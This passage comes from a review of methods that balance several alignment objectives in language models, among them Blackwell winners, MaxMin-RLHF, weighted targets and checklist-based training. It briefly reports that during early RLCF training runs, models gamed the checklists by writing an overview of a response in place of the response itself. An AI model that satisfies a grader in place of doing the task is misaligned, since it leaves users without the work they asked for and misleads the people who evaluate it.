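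Balancing objectives can greatly lower the score on one of them. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model only for helpfulness, it scored 0.76 on helpfulness, −0.42 on humour and −0.23 on harmlessness. With their method, the scores were 0.39, 0.22 and 0.17. Whoever chooses the target set has to decide whether gains like these justify losing about half of the helpfulness score.

In practice, Agnihotri and colleagues don't know the right minimums, so they regularly reset each one to a fraction of what a recent version of the model achieved. This keeps the minimums within reach, but they no longer reflect what anyone considers acceptable. If the fraction is 0.9 and the model only just meets each new minimum, a minimum of 60% on harmlessness would fall to about 21% after ten resets.

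*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) deals with groups of people instead of criteria. It learns a separate reward for each group and trains the model to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off. In one experiment, a majority wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced very positive reviews but did not account for the preference for short ones.

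This approach needs no weights or minimums, but which group counts as worst off can depend on an unstated choice of zero point for each group's rewards. Adding 10 to all of one group's Bradley-Terry rewards doesn't change any predictions, but it can change which group appears worst off. Winning probabilities avoid this problem because 1/2 means a tie on every criterion.

Xiong and Singh, whose target set consists of rewards, deal with the problem by assuming that every reward has the same average under a known base policy. This treats the base policy as equally good on every objective, which is also a judgement. Their target also requires choosing a weight for each objective, a level the combined reward has to reach, and an exponent p that controls how far a high reward can make up for a low one. With equal weights, rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.5 if p is 1, and to 0.4 if p is 0.5.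 As p approaches minus infinity, the combined reward approaches the lower reward, 0.1, so only the worst objective counts, much as only the worst-off group counts in MaxMin-RLHF.

Xiong and Singh tested their method on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had to be both harmless and helpful. Their method came closer to the target than three other methods for all five sets of weights. This is evidence that the method can approach a given target, but not that people would want that target.

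*Which Preferences to Train On?* leaves the choice to each user. The prompt begins with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and a single model adjusts its answer, so users who disagree don't need to settle on one set of weights. But in the paper's example, the instruction is followed by a request for help making a bomb. A user who wanted that help could ask for 0% harmlessness, so a developer would still have to set a minimum level of harmlessness that users can't change.

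Many users also don't know which weights they want. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to infer the weights from the prompt. The network learns from responses that people preferred, and gives the most weight to the objectives on which those responses scored highest. But a high score may only mean that an objective is easy to meet. If the rejected responses were just as harmless as the preferred ones, a high harmlessness score is no evidence that people cared about harmlessness. Xiong and Singh's method seems better. They ask people on which objective two responses differ most, and allow for the size of that difference.

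Most of these methods also rule out cycles within a criterion, because they give each response a numerical reward. Agnihotri and colleagues use comparisons directly, but Zhang and colleagues point out that comparing every response with a fixed policy avoids cycles. Each response then has a single winning percentage, which works like a reward.

| Method | What someone has to specify | Cycles within a criterion | When demands conflict |
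|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell winner | A target set | Allowed | Comes as close to the target as possible |
| Weighted preference matrices | Weights | Allowed | A large gain can make up for any loss |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | A main objective and minimums for the others | Sidestepped | The main objective gives way; no solution if the minimums clash |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | The number of groups | Ruled out within each group | The worst-off group comes first |
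| Xiong and Singh | Weights, an exponent and a level | Ruled out | Comes as close to the target as possible |
| *Which Preferences to Train On?* | Weights from each user | Ruled out | A large gain can make up for any loss |

### When groups want different targets

Suppose one group of passengers wants at least 0.40 on comfort and 0.10 on speed, and another wants the reverse. With the first pair of policies, a lottery can meet either target but not both. Xiong and Singh suggest two ways to combine targets, which we can also apply to winning probabilities. The first, consensus, keeps only the score vectors that every group accepts, which here are those with at least 0.40 on both criteria. The Blackwell winner is then an even mix of the two policies, which falls short by 0.15. The sizes of the groups don't affect this result.

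The second way minimises the average squared distance to the groups' targets, optionally weighted by group size. If the first group makes up 70% of passengers, the lottery picks the comfortable policy 62% of the time.

A group can gain by exaggerating its demands under both ways of combining the targets. Suppose the groups are equally large and the first one raises its comfort minimum from 0.40 to 0.60, which is more than any lottery can guarantee. The comfortable policy's share then rises from 50% to 70% either way.

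### Who chooses the criteria?

PROSPER avoids choosing minimums by setting them all equal, so the result depends on which criteria are on the checklist. Suppose someone adds music as a third criterion, along with a third driving policy that always wins on music but loses every comparison on comfort and speed. If all three minimums are 1/2, the Blackwell winner uses the new policy for a third of all rides. Lowering the minimum for music to zero brings back the even mix of the other two policies, so leaving a criterion off the checklist has the same effect as setting its minimum to zero.

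Listing a criterion twice does no harm under this approach, because it doesn't change the worst score. But if we average the items with equal weights, and comfort appears twice and speed once, comfort gets two-thirds of the total weight and the von Neumann winner puts all its probability on the comfortable policy.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), the paper that introduced RLCF, describes how a language model wrote the checklists that PROSPER trains on. Four small models first responded to each of 130,000 user instructions. A model with 72 billion parameters then listed the ways such responses could fail and rated the importance of each item from 0 to 100. Nobody asked the users who wrote the instructions to help or to check that the items matched what they wanted.

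The researchers compared these new checklists with simpler ones that the large model wrote without seeing any responses. They judged the checklists for 50 instructions from another dataset by hand, preferring the new ones in 56% of cases and the simpler ones in 38%. They also rated the new ones as more comprehensive (82 against 74). GPT-4o judged the checklists for all 500 instructions in that dataset and also preferred the new ones overall, but it rated them as less comprehensive (65 against 69). Because the two comprehensiveness ratings disagree, it is unclear which procedure leaves out more of what matters.

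In early training runs, models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, apparently because this satisfied the checklist items, which the large model had written. The researchers noticed the problem and added one item to every checklist, giving it the maximum importance. It requires a direct answer without off-topic material, in a tone that suits the request.

### Asking people for a target

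Researchers have long studied how to find out which trade-offs people want in decisions with several criteria. *Towards Fairness-Aware Multi-Objective Optimization* (2022) divides the methods by whether people state their preferences before, during or after the search for a solution. Stating them afterwards lets people see what is achievable, but it takes much more work with many objectives because there are so many possible trade-offs to show. Stating them during the search is a compromise. For a Blackwell winner, a designer could propose a target, look at the resulting lottery and its guaranteed scores, and then adjust the minimums.

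*User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2025) treats it as well established that people struggle to put numbers on their preferences. They may therefore find it easier to compare possible results than to name a minimum. In *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023), the decision-maker compares two lists of scores, each with one score per objective. We could similarly ask someone whether they would prefer guaranteed scores of 0.25 on both comfort and speed, or 0.40 on comfort and 0.10 on speed. If they have one favourite split and like others less the further they are from it, seven questions are enough to find the best lottery to the nearest percentage point.

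More criteria would require many more questions. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) found that asking people to rank or group several results worked better than asking about pairs, and that people liked ranking most. Adding comparisons with obvious answers also helped. For example, any real result is worse than an imaginary one with the best score on every objective.

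People answering such questions need to know which options are being compared, because an option's guaranteed score depends on its strongest rival. In the driving study, policy C failed the second target's quickness requirement against policy B, the fastest policy. Leaving B out would have removed that failure without changing how C drives.

Even a careful procedure can't show that a target is correct. Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024) explain in *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding* that a decision, unlike a weather forecast, may have no right answer to check it against. We can still check whether people accept the lottery that a target produces, as the second phase of the driving study did.

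If a group has to agree on a target, its preferences can also be circular, since three people could rank three targets in the same pattern as Condorcet's voters. With two criteria, the possible splits between comfort and speed lie on a line. If each person likes a split less the further it is from their favourite, Black's result about candidates on a line applies, and the median person's favourite beats or ties every other split. With three or more criteria, the splits no longer lie on a line, so there may be no split that beats or ties all the others. The group could then choose its target by drawing from a von Neumann winner over the proposed targets.
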